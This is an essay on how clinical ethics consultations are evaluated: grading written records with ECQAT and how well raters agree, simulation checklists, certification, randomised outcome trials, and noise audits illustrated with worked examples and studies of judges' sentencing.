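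Raters judge the record as a whole because, according to Kenneth Berkowitz, the VA's chief of ethics consultation, the elements depend on one another. An adviser might ask whether a patient's daughter has the authority to decide, then write a fine analysis of whether treatment is futile. If raters added up marks for each element, that record could earn a respectable total without answering the adviser's question. But a single score can hide why raters disagree. One may give a 2 because the record includes too few facts, and another a 3 because the argument is good.

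### How far raters agree

A hospital can use the scores only if different raters give similar ones. Magnus's editorial *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, published with the tool, reports agreement of only 43 per cent on the four-point scale. The developers had already chosen four points over six because raters were unlikely to agree on finer distinctions. When raters only had to choose pass or fail, agreement rose to 74 per cent, which Magnus considers reasonable.

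If these figures are simple percentages of matching scores, some of the matches are due to chance. Two raters choosing at random among four scores would agree 25 per cent of the time, and with only pass and fail they would agree 50 per cent. A common correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the largest possible improvement on chance. For the four-point scale this gives (0.43 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.24, and for pass or fail (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. Corrected agreement is therefore higher for pass or fail, but it is still only about half of the possible improvement on chance.

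Even this may be generous. If two raters each passed 80 per cent of records at random, they would agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In that case, an agreement of 74 per cent would be only 6 percentage points better than chance.

The developers hoped that training would make ratings more reliable. For *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation* (2018), Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues recruited 28 ethics consultants for a six-session online course. In each session, participants and teachers rated and discussed one or two records. The researchers compared the participants' ratings with scores that experts had set, having decided in advance that agreement of at least 80 per cent would be good enough.

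Participants improved with practice and liked the course, but only a minority reached 80 per cent. They were generally better at telling acceptable records from unacceptable ones than at giving the exact score. They were also more accurate when they gave a record a 1 or a 4. Pearlman and colleagues conclude that raters may need more sessions or a different kind of course.

Some of this pattern may come from the scale. A rater who confuses a 3 with a 4 gets the exact score wrong but still correctly calls the record acceptable. A record that deserves a 4 can only be scored too low, whereas one that deserves a 2 can be scored too low or too high. The participants may therefore have done better at the extremes even if they found those records no easier to assess.

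"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with other experts. A biopsy can show that a radiologist misread a scan, but no comparable test can show that these experts gave a record the wrong score. If the experts gave too much credit to records that cite the research literature, a participant who picked up the same habit would become more accurate by the study's measure but worse at recognising good reasoning. Training can therefore make the tool more reliable without showing that the experts' standard is right.

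Ethicists outside the VA have had similar difficulties. In *Quality Assessment of Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2021), Nadolny, Nowak and colleagues applied the tool to 21 records at a German university. Rating a record took 11 minutes on average, which is short enough for routine use. The case information, the analysis and the recommendations were the hardest to judge, because raters may expect different amounts of detail. In some records, the raters could not tell where the analysis ended and the recommendations began.

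Informal review is easier to organise but may reveal less about differences in quality. At one hospital, colleagues could comment online on each other's consultations. *The use of an online comment system in clinical ethics consultation* reports that they expressed approval or agreement in 87 per cent of 159 cases. Whether the consultations were very good or colleagues were being polite, praise this common does little to separate the best consultants from the rest.

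### Checklists for simulated consultations

Nadolny and colleagues also point out that ECQAT leaves out communication, which they consider essential to a consultation and perhaps its core. An adviser who talked over the daughter for half an hour may still write an excellent note. Ethicists at Loyola University Chicago developed a different tool, Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES), partly because interpersonal skills are hard to assess on paper. As *Developing an Evaluation Tool for Assessing Clinical Ethics Consultation Skills* explains, a trained rater watches a video of a consultant handling a simulated case and checks for specific behaviours.

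For each item in Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric*, the rater chooses "done", "not done" or "done incorrectly". A consultant who gives her name but does not explain her role gets "done incorrectly", as does one who asks only some of the people in the room to introduce themselves. A trainee can get the same rating for a more serious omission. *Ethicists Strive to Make Training for Consults More Consistent* (2022) gives the example of someone who asks about the medical team's values but not those of the patient or the person deciding on his behalf.

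The ACES team also had to decide how well someone must use the checklist to pass its online training. In *What Is the Minimal Competency for a Clinical Ethics Consult Simulation*, Wasson, Adams and colleagues describe how a committee set the pass mark for a video about a dispute over futile treatment. For each of the 31 items, committee members estimated the probability that a minimally competent consultant would answer correctly. They might give 0.95 to an obvious item and 0.6 to a subtle one. The estimates averaged 0.80, so a minimally competent consultant should get about 0.80 × 31 = 24.8 items right. After looking at the results of 31 pilot users, the committee set the pass mark at 24.

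This mark applies to people learning to rate the videos, not to the consultants in them. A learner earns a point by giving the same answer as the experts, so her score measures agreement with experts, as accuracy does in the ECQAT study. Wasson and colleagues say using the mark in live training needs further research.

ACES items are more concrete than judgments of how good an argument is, and many describe behavior that any observer can see. But some assume a particular view of the consultant's role. One item requires the consultant to correct people who misunderstand her role, which ACES defines as facilitating and informing rather than directing. A consultant who believes she should tell the doctors which option is right would lose credit on this item, even if her moral judgment were excellent. ACES therefore partly measures whether a consultant follows the profession's conventions.

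Frush and Curlin (2026) object to those conventions. They argue that ethicists once used practical reason to make moral judgments and recommendations, but now mostly keep their own moral views out of consultations and negotiate between the parties. In their account, reliability, reproducibility and patient autonomy have replaced practical reason. If they are right, a checklist like this one could worsen the problem by rewarding advisers for the parts of the job that are easiest to standardise. ECQAT is less open to the objection because it requires an ethical analysis that justifies the conclusions.

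### Portfolios and the certification exam

A single record or simulation is a small sample of an adviser's work. In the mid-2010s ASBH tried out portfolios, which would give assessors a larger sample. Each candidate had to submit detailed discussions of six cases she had led or jointly led, and one-page descriptions of six more. According to Health Care Ethics USA, each detailed discussion had to include at least a narrative of the case, a synopsis, the ethical issues, an assessment, a recommendation and the outcome.

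Fins, Kodish and colleagues (2016), in *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, evaluated 23 portfolios and found the method feasible and the scores reasonably widely spread. Scores must vary to distinguish between candidates, but variation is not enough, because differences in reviewers' strictness could produce it even if all the candidates were equally good. Magnus notes that the reviewers were trained inconsistently, and thinks it was perhaps a mistake to name who had passed at such an early stage.

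The organisers planned an oral examination for those who passed. Magnus argues that candidates who failed should take it as well, although they would be hard to recruit. If they also did badly in the oral examination, assessors would have more reason to trust both methods. If they did well, at least one of the methods would be in doubt. Agreement between the two would still not show that the candidates' decisions were good, because a candidate who is good at defending her decisions would probably do well on paper and in person either way.

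Portfolios also let candidates leave out their worst cases. Berkowitz suggests that evaluators using ECQAT could periodically draw a random sample of records instead. An adviser who handles forty cases a year would then have to write up all forty carefully. The median US hospital in the previous section handles three a year, so a reviewer there could read every record but would learn little about any one adviser.

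The US certification for healthcare ethics consultants (HEC-C) dates from 2018 and relies on a written exam, whose content came from an ASBH study of what ethics consultants do. Candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of relevant experience in the past four years. *Ethicists Strive to Make Training for Consults More Consistent* points out that the criteria do not assess how candidates conduct a consultation. Relias Media's *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* reported an early count of 225 applications and 209 people certified.

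Few consultants have the certificate. Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* reports that the United States has more than 27,000 ethics consultants, of whom 779 had earned it by June 2023. By August 2026, the program's public directory listed 1,010 people, according to Fox's *One Letter Apart*.

Fox, who holds the certificate herself, argues that hospitals can judge a credential without specialist knowledge of ethics. They can ask whether an independent body has accredited it, whether it requires practical experience, and whether candidates must pass an exam that is separate from a course. HEC-C meets all three criteria. A newer credential with nearly identical initials, HCEC-C, appears to meet none, and the only assessments Fox could find for it were open-book course exams. These checks can help a hospital avoid a weak credential, but they concern how well an organisation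 runs its exam and do not establish that people who pass make better moral decisions.

An exam can test whether a consultant knows the law on surrogate decisions, but for cases like the ventilator one, its writers must either leave out the moral question or accept the answer most experts prefer. *Developing Novel Tools for Bioethics Education* argues more broadly that a limited number of multiple-choice questions cannot cover even the basic issues a clinical ethicist faces. It proposes written documentation instead, which trainees use to practise identifying issues, reasoning through them and justifying recommendations.

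### What a good record can hide

A rater who reads only the record depends on the adviser for the facts. She will notice a missing prognosis, because every case of this kind needs one, but not a missing fact that she had no reason to expect. Suppose the friend also mentioned that the patient had recently changed his mind about ventilators, and the adviser forgot to write this down. The strong record in the table would look the same and still score 4, even though its main argument would no longer hold.

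An adviser can also reach a decision for a bad reason and find a good argument for it afterwards. An adviser who wants treatment to continue because the bed earns the hospital money could write a thoughtful defence of the daughter's role and never mention the money. Others may leave things out from tact, because many patients can now read their own medical notes and relatives may see them too. In the case of Mr. Schumann, whose family relied on his pension, an adviser might hesitate to record her suspicions even if they had rightly shaped her advice.

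The opposite error is also common, since good advisers may write poor records or none. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Make Changes to Improve Consult Documentation*, reports that the VA's database used to require entries in 26 fields for each case, and some ethicists avoided documenting their consultations. A hospital that graded only the existing records would have over-represented the consultants most willing to fill in forms. The VA reduced the fields to six: a description of the case, the ethical concern, the question, the analysis, the recommendations and the plan. Ethicists then documented more consultations and finished their records an average of 4.5 days sooner.

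The new form makes records easier to find and compare, but its fields closely match the elements that ECQAT raters look for, so consultants may score better simply because the form reminds them what to include. Studies of ordinary medical notes suggest that this effect can be large. *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality* compared 144 notes written before a structured format was introduced with 144 written in it. The average quality score rose from 64 to 77, and the score for adverse reactions, such as those to medicines, rose from 26 to 85. That helps the next doctor who needs to know about an allergy, but it doesn't show that the doctors who wrote the notes had become better at diagnosis.

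Software can now also supply much of the polish. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, two reviewers rated notes from before and after doctors began using AI to help write them, without knowing which were which. One reviewer's average rating for overall quality rose from 4.00 to 4.63, while the other's fell from 4.58 to 4.44. Researchers have also used ECQAT to score ethics notes written by ChatGPT. An adviser who gives a language model her rough notes may get back a record with a clear question and a tidy analysis, so a rater can no longer assume the reasoning in it is hers.

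Berkowitz answers critics by saying "that's the way much of healthcare quality is judged now". He sees no way to assess the content of a consultation without a standard rubric and experts who read the record. The comparison with other healthcare only partly supports him. Trials have shown that a certain drug saves the lives of heart patients, so an auditor can check records to see whether patients received it. No such trials support ECQAT. In his editorial, Magnus asked for research on how its scores relate to other measures, including outcomes. The VA's recent database changes make records easier to write but do not test that relationship.

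A better defence of grading records is that the record is itself part of the patient's care. If the patient's breathing fails at night, the doctor on shift may have to decide from the note alone whether to restart the ventilator. Toby Schonfeld, who directs the VA's ethics centre, similarly says in Kusterbeck's article that poor documentation makes it hard for clinicians to understand and carry out a recommendation. A vague note is therefore a fault even if the adviser's decision was excellent, and a rater can demonstrate that fault without an answer key.

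The VA also intends ECQAT for coaching consultants and finding records that need improvement, and it supplements the scores with site visits and participant surveys. For those purposes, it may be enough to learn that a consultant keeps forgetting to explain her recommendations. But a hospital that used the scores to choose between a consultant with a 3 and one with a 4 would be relying on a distinction that trained raters often disagree on.

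## Judging ethics consultations by their results

A good written record shows how an adviser reached her recommendation, but not what happened afterwards. Hospitals judge much of their work by results, such as how many patients survive an operation, and researchers have tried for decades to judge ethics consultations the same way. They have measured how long patients spent in intensive care, how much treatment looked futile in hindsight and how many disputes ended in agreement, and they have asked staff and families whether they were satisfied.

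### Four domains of quality

The second edition of the US standards for ethics consultants named four domains of quality: ethicality, satisfaction of the people involved, resolution of the conflict, and education that leads to knowledge. In *Measuring Quality in Ethics Consultation*, Bliss, Oppenlander and colleagues (2016) describe a project at an academic medical centre that was, as far as they knew, the first to measure all four directly. Their tools included weekly case conferences and satisfaction surveys after consultations.

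Satisfaction, resolution and education are fairly easy to measure. In the ventilator case, a hospital can ask the daughter whether she was satisfied, note whether she and the doctors agreed on a plan, and test whether the nurses now know who may decide for an unconscious patient. Ethicality is hard to measure because it concerns whether the plan was morally sound, which no later event reveals. Colleagues can discuss the question at a case conference, but their verdict is an opinion, and a tool such as ECQAT grades only the written record.

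*Improve ethics consults based on feedback and critique* makes a similar point about research methods. A randomised trial can show whether consultations save money, a review of notes whether consultants followed a procedure, and a survey whether participants were satisfied. None of these methods can answer the central question, which the article calls intractable.

### The 2003 trial

In 2003 Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published a large randomised trial of ethics consultation in the medical journal *JAMA*. They expected consultations to shorten hospital stays and life-sustaining treatment for patients who died, without causing more deaths. According to Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, nurses in seven US intensive care units looked for adult patients whose treatment involved a conflict over values, or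 soon would. The conflict could be within the medical team, within the family or between the two, and was often about whether to continue aggressive treatment or switch to comfort care.

The researchers randomly assigned 278 of the 551 patients to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to receive usual care. If the treating doctor agreed, a consultant identified the ethical problem, presented options to the people involved, offered a follow-up meeting and wrote a note in the chart. The main comparison included only patients who died in hospital.

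| Average for patients who died in hospital | Consultation offered | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| Days in intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Days of artificial nutrition and hydration | 7.36 | 8.38 |

All the differences except the one in nutrition and hydration were statistically significant. More patients died in the consultation group (173, or 63 per cent) than under usual care (156, or 57.8 per cent), but this difference could be due to chance. Schneiderman and colleagues concluded that consultations reduced treatment that was probably "nonbeneficial" without affecting mortality.

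Only 211 of the 278 patients in the consultation group actually had a consultation, and 77 patients in the usual-care group also had one because any staff member could still request it. Such mixing usually makes a real effect look smaller. Uday Nanavaty, a critical care physician who comments on the trial in the same article, worries more about the deaths. He notes that in a larger trial, a five-point difference in deaths might have been significant, which would support people who fear that consultations are a pretext for "pulling the plug".

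*Ethical case interventions for adult patients* (2019), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, includes ratings of ethics consultations from 255 health professionals and from 108 patients, relatives and other surrogates. The consultation was rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness by 87 per cent of the patients and surrogates and 92 per cent of the professionals. Fewer thought it had helped to resolve the ethical issues (71 and 74 per cent), and more than a quarter of each group found it stressful. Everyone who gave a rating had been through a consultation, so the figures cannot show whether these people would have been less satisfied without one.

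### Later trials and reviews

The Cochrane reviewers searched for controlled studies up to September 2018 and found only four, all randomised trials in intensive care, with 1,165 patients in total. An earlier 70-patient trial by Schneiderman's group had found a larger effect than the 2003 trial. Among patients who died, those in the consultation group had spent nine fewer days in intensive care than those who were not.

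Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, tested whether an ethicist could help before a conflict developed. The ethicist became involved once a patient had spent five days in intensive care, whether or not anyone had reported a problem. The trial included 384 patients and found no clear difference in length of stay or time on a ventilator among those who died. In the ethicist's group, fewer patients and surrogates were satisfied with care (74.8 against 83.6 per cent), but slightly more staff were satisfied (86.1 against 81.4 per cent). Both differences could be due to chance, but the Cochrane reviewers suggest that a hospital-run service may lean towards satisfying the hospital's staff.

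The fourth trial, in Taiwan, offered consultations when doctors or nurses asked for them. The people involved failed to reach consensus on 5 of 33 patients with a consultation and 22 of 29 without one. The median hospital stay was also 45 days shorter with a consultation.

When the reviewers pooled all four trials, patients in the consultation groups were 10 per cent more likely to die, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 per cent less likely to 23 per cent more. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome, partly because the trials were small and poorly reported. By their own calculation, the interval for the difference in intensive care stays in the 2003 trial runs from 3.4 days shorter to half a day longer, so even the trial's main finding is less secure than it first appears. No trial reported on moral distress, quality of life or patients' involvement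 in decisions.

Other reviewers have been more positive. In Relias Media's *Ethicists have more evidence that consults are effective but outcomes inconsistent*, critical care physician Selena Au says her group's 2018 review found high satisfaction, a greater chance of consensus and little sign of harm. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units* (2022), an overview of earlier reviews, reports that ethics consultation shortens intensive care stays by 1.21 days without affecting mortality, and rates this evidence moderate to high in quality. That rating is hard to reconcile with Cochrane's, given how few trials exist.

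Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, did not limit their search to trials. The 48 studies they found had no standard set of outcomes and seldom used validated tools. Recent work still relies heavily on the old measures. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (2026) draws on the 2003 trial for deaths, length of stay and time on a ventilator. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* measures length of stay, days on a ventilator and the time until doctors withdraw treatment.

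### What a shorter stay assumes

If a patient on a ventilator dies three days earlier because of an ethics consultation, the consultation may have spared him unwanted treatment or deprived him of three days of life he would have wanted. A researcher who counts the shorter hospital stay as a benefit is assuming that stopping treatment was right.

The word "nonbeneficial" can hide this assumption. Andereck and colleagues applied it to all life-sustaining treatment of patients who had been in intensive care for five days and then died before discharge. Two patients might have the same illness, the same treatment and the same even chance of survival. If one dies and the other goes home, this definition counts only the first patient's treatment as nonbeneficial, although both decisions to treat were equally reasonable. The Cochrane reviewers also question the label, because some of the treatment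 probably matched what the patients wanted.

Looking only at patients who died can also make extra deaths look like an improvement. Suppose that under usual care 58 of every 100 patients die, after an average of 11.6 days. Consultations change nothing for these 58, but they persuade five other families to stop treatment on day three for patients who would otherwise have survived. Now 63 patients die, after an average of (58 × 11.6 + 5 × 3) / 63 = 10.9 days. A trial would record the 0.7-day drop as less nonbeneficial treatment, even though it is entirely due to the five extra deaths. There is no evidence that this happened in 2003, but the averages could not have ruled it out.

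The extra deaths would not prove that the advice was bad either. The five patients might have refused treatment if they had been able to speak. The Cochrane reviewers point out that a rise in mortality would be unsurprising, because so many consultations concern limiting treatment and some patients want to die without intensive care.

A trial that finds no change in length of stay is just as hard to interpret. An adviser might help ten patients avoid four days of treatment they would have refused, and help another ten receive four extra days they wanted. She would have improved the care of all twenty without changing the average length of stay.

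The bioethicist Thomas May accepts that consultations often shorten hospital stays, because many people choose to stop painful treatment that offers them little. In Kusterbeck (2024), *Ethics Consult Requestors Validate Value of Ethicists, Voice Concerns About Access*, he argues that shortening stays should not be the goal. Shorter stays save the hospital money, so families would have good reason to distrust an adviser with that goal.

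Health Care Ethics USA describes a more careful method, which compares observed results with expected ones. This could correct for ethics consultants seeing unusually sick patients. But if the expected figure comes from what hospitals normally do, the comparison measures only how far a patient's care departed from normal practice, which may itself be wrong.

### Whether patients got what they wanted

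Some results are less contested than a shorter stay. Bell and colleagues argue that an outcome may be more defensible if it fits the patient's enduring values, or if it avoids harms that patients and clinicians agree are undesirable, such as pain. ASBH's draft standards similarly tie the best decision to the patient's values and preferences, along with the doctors' medical judgment. The Cochrane reviewers suggest comparing patients' end-of-life care with their documented wishes, as studies of end-of-life discussions have done. *A two-center pilot study on the effects of clinical ethics support* proposes a similar check in psychiatry, of whether any coercive measure was of the type the patient preferred.

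Checking whether patients received the care they had asked for would be better than counting days. A case would count as a success if a patient who had refused a ventilator in writing died without one, and as a failure if a patient who had asked for every useful treatment died after treatment was withdrawn early. Suppose two advisers each handle 100 consultations, and 20 of each adviser's patients left clear instructions. If 19 of the first adviser's patients and 11 of the second's received the care they had asked for, the hospital should investigate the second adviser's cases, first checking whether the doctors had ignored her advice.

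The measure is much less useful for the other 80 patients. The man on the ventilator left no instructions, so somebody has to work out what he wanted. If the adviser does this herself, she will almost always appear to succeed, whether she records that he refused ventilators and recommends withdrawal or records that his wishes are unknown and recommends continuing. An independent reviewer who didn't know the outcome could judge his wishes instead, but would still have to weigh the friend's report against the daughter's view.

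Clear instructions don't remove every moral question either. The measure would count continued treatment of Mr. Schumann as a failure. This relies on the moral assumption, which may well be right, that his signed directive outweighs his family's account of what he would want now.

Under ASBH's draft, patients may refuse any treatment but may not demand one that doctors consider medically inappropriate. A hospital could therefore be right not to fulfill a documented request for treatment. The measure works best for clear refusals by patients who understood what they were refusing, and these are among the easier cases in hospital ethics.

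### Satisfaction, agreement and distress

May also describes a case in which satisfaction ratings would have been misleading. A patient with developmental disabilities, who relied on family for daily care, became acutely ill but was expected to recover fully. The patient considered life before the illness very good. The family thought that life was not worth returning to, and a nurse asked for an ethics consultation. According to May, the ethicists made the appropriate recommendation, but only the nurse would have called the consultation valuable in a survey. An adviser who sided with the family would probably have been rated higher, even though the advice would have been much worse.

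This example is convincing because most people would agree that the patient's view should prevail. There is no such agreement in the ventilator case, so a hospital could not tell whether the daughter was dissatisfied because the adviser was wrong or because the adviser disagreed with her.

Different people can also call a consultation effective for incompatible reasons. In Relias Media's *How Effective Is Ethics?*, the ethicist Cheyn Onarecker says the medical team may be pleased that the consultant moved the family in a certain direction, the hospital may be pleased that an expensive treatment stopped, and the family may be pleased that the consultant agreed with them. Clinicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles valued the support of a consultation regardless of its outcome. Such support is useful, but a high rating for it is weak evidence that the recommendation was good.

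*Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams* (2026) reports that teams and hospices that used ethics consultation more often were more satisfied with the services available to them, with correlations of about 0.6. They may have used it more often because the advice was good, but easy access or advice they wanted to hear could produce the same correlation.

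Agreement has a similar weakness as a measure, because people can agree on a bad plan. A fall in moral distress, which staff feel when they believe they are taking part in something wrong, has the same problem. Staff interviewed for *The VALUE Study* thought their ethics service helped to prevent moral distress, especially among nurses. A nurse who believes it is cruel to keep a patient on a ventilator will feel better when the doctors remove it, whether or not the patient would have wanted that. Her relief matters for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the adviser was right.

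These measures become riskier when a hospital uses them to judge individual consultants. Kusterbeck (2024) reports in *Was the Consult Effective?* that Northwell Health in New York surveys everyone who requests a consultation and uses the results to help measure each consultant's quality. A doctor who requests a consultation because he wants to stop treatment will rate the consultant, but the patient's daughter, who objects, may never receive the survey. Ellen Fox warns in Relias Media's article on Au's review that focusing on easily measured outcomes, such as requesters' satisfaction, can create perverse incentives. Developers who rely on users' approval of an AI system's moral advice face a similar risk.

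Surveys can still uncover faults that a hospital can check. If the daughter reports that the adviser never spoke to her, or arrived after the doctors had withdrawn the ventilator, the hospital can compare her account with the chart and what the staff remember. Either failure would be a reason to change how the service works, even if withdrawing the ventilator was the right decision.

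## Noise audits: measuring scatter without knowing the right answer

In a noise audit, several judges independently decide the same cases, and the auditor measures how much their decisions scatter. The auditor doesn't need to know which decision is right. A hospital, for example, can use a noise audit to find out whether a family would have received the same recommendation if a different adviser had been on duty. A satisfaction survey would only show how the family felt about the recommendation they received.

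### The back of the target

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote a book about this kind of scatter, *Noise* (2021). An excerpt, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describes four teams at a shooting range. The five members of each team share a rifle and fire one shot each. Team A's shots cluster around the bull's-eye. Team B's shots are just as close together but off to one side, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Team C's shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye, and Team D's scatter widely around a point some distance from it.

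Someone looking at the targets from behind can see the holes but not the bull's-eye. She cannot tell whether Team A or Team B shot better, but she can see that Teams C and D are noisy and measure their scatter as accurately as she could from the front.

A hospital can see how much its ethics advisers disagree without knowing who is right. If three of five advisers recommend taking a patient off the ventilator and two recommend continuing, their judgments are scattered. If all five recommend withdrawal, there is no scatter, but they could all be right or all be wrong.

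The book relates scatter to error with a formula, which applies to any case that has a right answer on a numerical scale:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the judgments and the right answer. Bias is the average judgment minus the right answer, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, so noise² is their variance. For example, if the right rating is 6 and three advisers give 2, 4 and 6, their errors are −4, −2 and 0, and the mean squared error is (16 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 6.67. The average rating is 4, so bias is −2 and bias² is 4. The ratings differ from their average by −2, 0 and 2, so noise² is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67. Bias² and noise² add up to the mean squared error, 6.67. An auditor who didn't know the right rating could still calculate noise², but not bias².

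Noise has several sources, which add up in the same way:

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) illustrates these terms with radiotherapy, where doctors outline the area to treat on a scan. Level noise occurs when one doctor consistently outlines larger areas than another. Pattern noise occurs when doctors respond differently to a particular type of tumour. Part of pattern noise is stable and would reappear whenever the same doctors saw the same scans. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness or time pressure. To separate the two, an auditor has to show the same judge the same case more than once.

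### A worked audit

Three ethics consultants, A, B and C, read the same three cases and rate how strongly they favour continuing treatment in each, from 0 to 10. The family's plea for treatment grows stronger from case 1 to case 3, and so does the evidence that the patient would have refused it.

| Consultant | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
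| C | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.67 | 2.67 | 18.67 | 8.00 |

The bottom row gives the variance of the three ratings in each case, and the average of these variances, 8.0, is the noise variance. To find the level noise, the auditor compares each consultant's average with the overall average of 5. The differences are 0, 2 and −2, so the variance due to level noise is (0 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 2.67. The remaining 5.33 is pattern noise.

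Consultant C causes most of the noise. B always gives 2 points more than A, so the two rank the cases in the same order. C ranks them in the opposite order. Without C, the noise variance would be 1.0, all of it level noise.

The audit does not show that C is wrong. A and B may be responding to the family's plea, and C to the patient's likely refusal. If the refusal should settle the matter, C is the only one of the three who handled the cases well. The table below shows the mean squared error if A's ratings are exactly right and if C's are, and the effect of two possible remedies. Bias² is averaged over the three cases.

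| Who is right | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error | Error after dropping C | Error after averaging all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.67 | 8.00 | 10.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| C | 14.67 | 8.00 | 22.67 | 34.00 | 14.67 |

Dropping C reduces the noise variance from 8 to 1 whoever is right. The error falls sharply if A is right but rises by half if C is right, because the hospital has then dropped the only consultant whose ratings were correct. Averaging the three ratings is safer because it removes the noise and leaves the bias unchanged, so the error falls by 8 in both rows. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony recommends averaging independent judgments.

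An average is less useful when the doctors have to choose between two actions. If their average rating for continuing the ventilator is 4, they must still either continue or withdraw it. If both options are acceptable, there may also be no single right rating to measure error against.

C may also agree with B completely but have read the scale backwards. Subtracting each of C's ratings from 10 gives 4, 7 and 10, which are B's ratings. The auditor would have to ask C, because a misread scale and a deep moral disagreement can produce identical numbers.

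For yes-or-no decisions, scatter can show that some judges must be wrong. If seven of ten advisers recommend withdrawal, three recommend continuing, and only one answer is right, then at least three advisers are mistaken. The auditor can't tell whether the three or the seven are wrong. If all ten agree, the audit reveals no errors, but all ten could still be wrong.

### Judges sentencing the same offenders

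Some of the most detailed noise audits come from criminal courts. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes an experiment with 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Over six weeks in the spring of 1974, the judges received about thirty presentence reports, which describe an offender's crime and background, and chose a sentence for each. The first twenty reports came from real cases, with names, places and dates changed. No judge received a case he had sentenced himself.

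In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. In a bank robbery case, at least six judges chose 15 years or more, and at least six others chose 5 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. With the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case excluded, they still disagreed about prison in 12 cases.

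To check whether the scatter was level noise, with some judges harsh overall and others lenient, Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in thirteen of the cases from 1 (most severe) to 50 (least severe). Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three places of the middle, but 26 of them had given one of the ten most severe sentences in at least one case and one of the ten least severe in another. Only three of the 50 judges were consistently severe or consistently lenient, so most of the scatter was pattern noise.

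Experience did not seem to reduce the scatter. Judges who had served for more than five years disagreed widely with one another, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people learn little from practice without clear feedback.

The judges never met the offenders and knew nobody would serve the sentences, so they may have thought less carefully than they would in court. Partridge and Eldridge accept that this could have exaggerated the disagreement, but they doubt the effect was large. Experienced judges disagreed about as much as the whole group did, even on types of crime they saw often.

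*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reported a national survey that separated the sources of variation statistically. In 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal judges and asked them to sentence offenders in 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery or fraud. Each case gave seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The main analysis covered 208 judges.

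| Decision | Variation due to the case | Variation due to the judge's general tendency | Variation due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The judge's general tendency corresponds to level noise. Most of the interactions in prison terms arose because judges reacted differently to the same fact, which is pattern noise. For example, some judges treated bank robbery as much more serious than fraud, while others saw less difference between them. Such reactions explained 22.8 per cent of the variation in prison terms, and general tendencies explained another 21 per cent. Differences between judges therefore explained 43.8 per cent of the variation, almost as much as the 45 per cent due to the cases.

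When courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can find level noise without an experiment, because each judge should receive a similar mix of cases. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of US asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Such comparisons show that outcomes depend on which judge hears the case, but they don't show how two judges would have decided the same application.

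### Variation among ethics consultants

Researchers have studied ethics consultants much less thoroughly. In 1993 Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking asked consultants what they would recommend for patients in a persistent vegetative state, a condition in which a person may open their eyes but shows no awareness. The consultants disagreed considerably about whether to continue the treatment keeping these patients alive. Fox, Daskal and Stocking published a follow-up in 2007, *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state*.

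Under US professional standards, ethics consultants' recommendations should fit the scholarly literature, professional statements, law and policy. For *On What Grounds?*, Turner, Brummett and Salter (2025) asked 95 ethics consultants and educators which references they used in their work. The respondents listed 451 references, 315 of them unique, with little overlap even on the same topic.

This is weaker evidence than the sentencing studies, because the respondents didn't decide the same cases. Two consultants can cite different books and give the same advice. In an article by Kusterbeck, Turner says respondents named different textbooks on standards for making decisions on a patient's behalf, but the textbooks made the same point. However, two of the most frequently cited references on potentially inappropriate treatment were professional statements that define the term differently. Consultants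 who relied on different statements could reach different conclusions about withdrawing life support.

A hospital could easily audit its own service. In the McKinsey interview, Kahneman says that case conferences would be an ideal setting for a noise audit, but most of them waste the opportunity. One person usually prepares the case and gives the others something to agree with. If everyone in a consultation wrote down a recommendation before the discussion, the hospital could see how much they initially differed.

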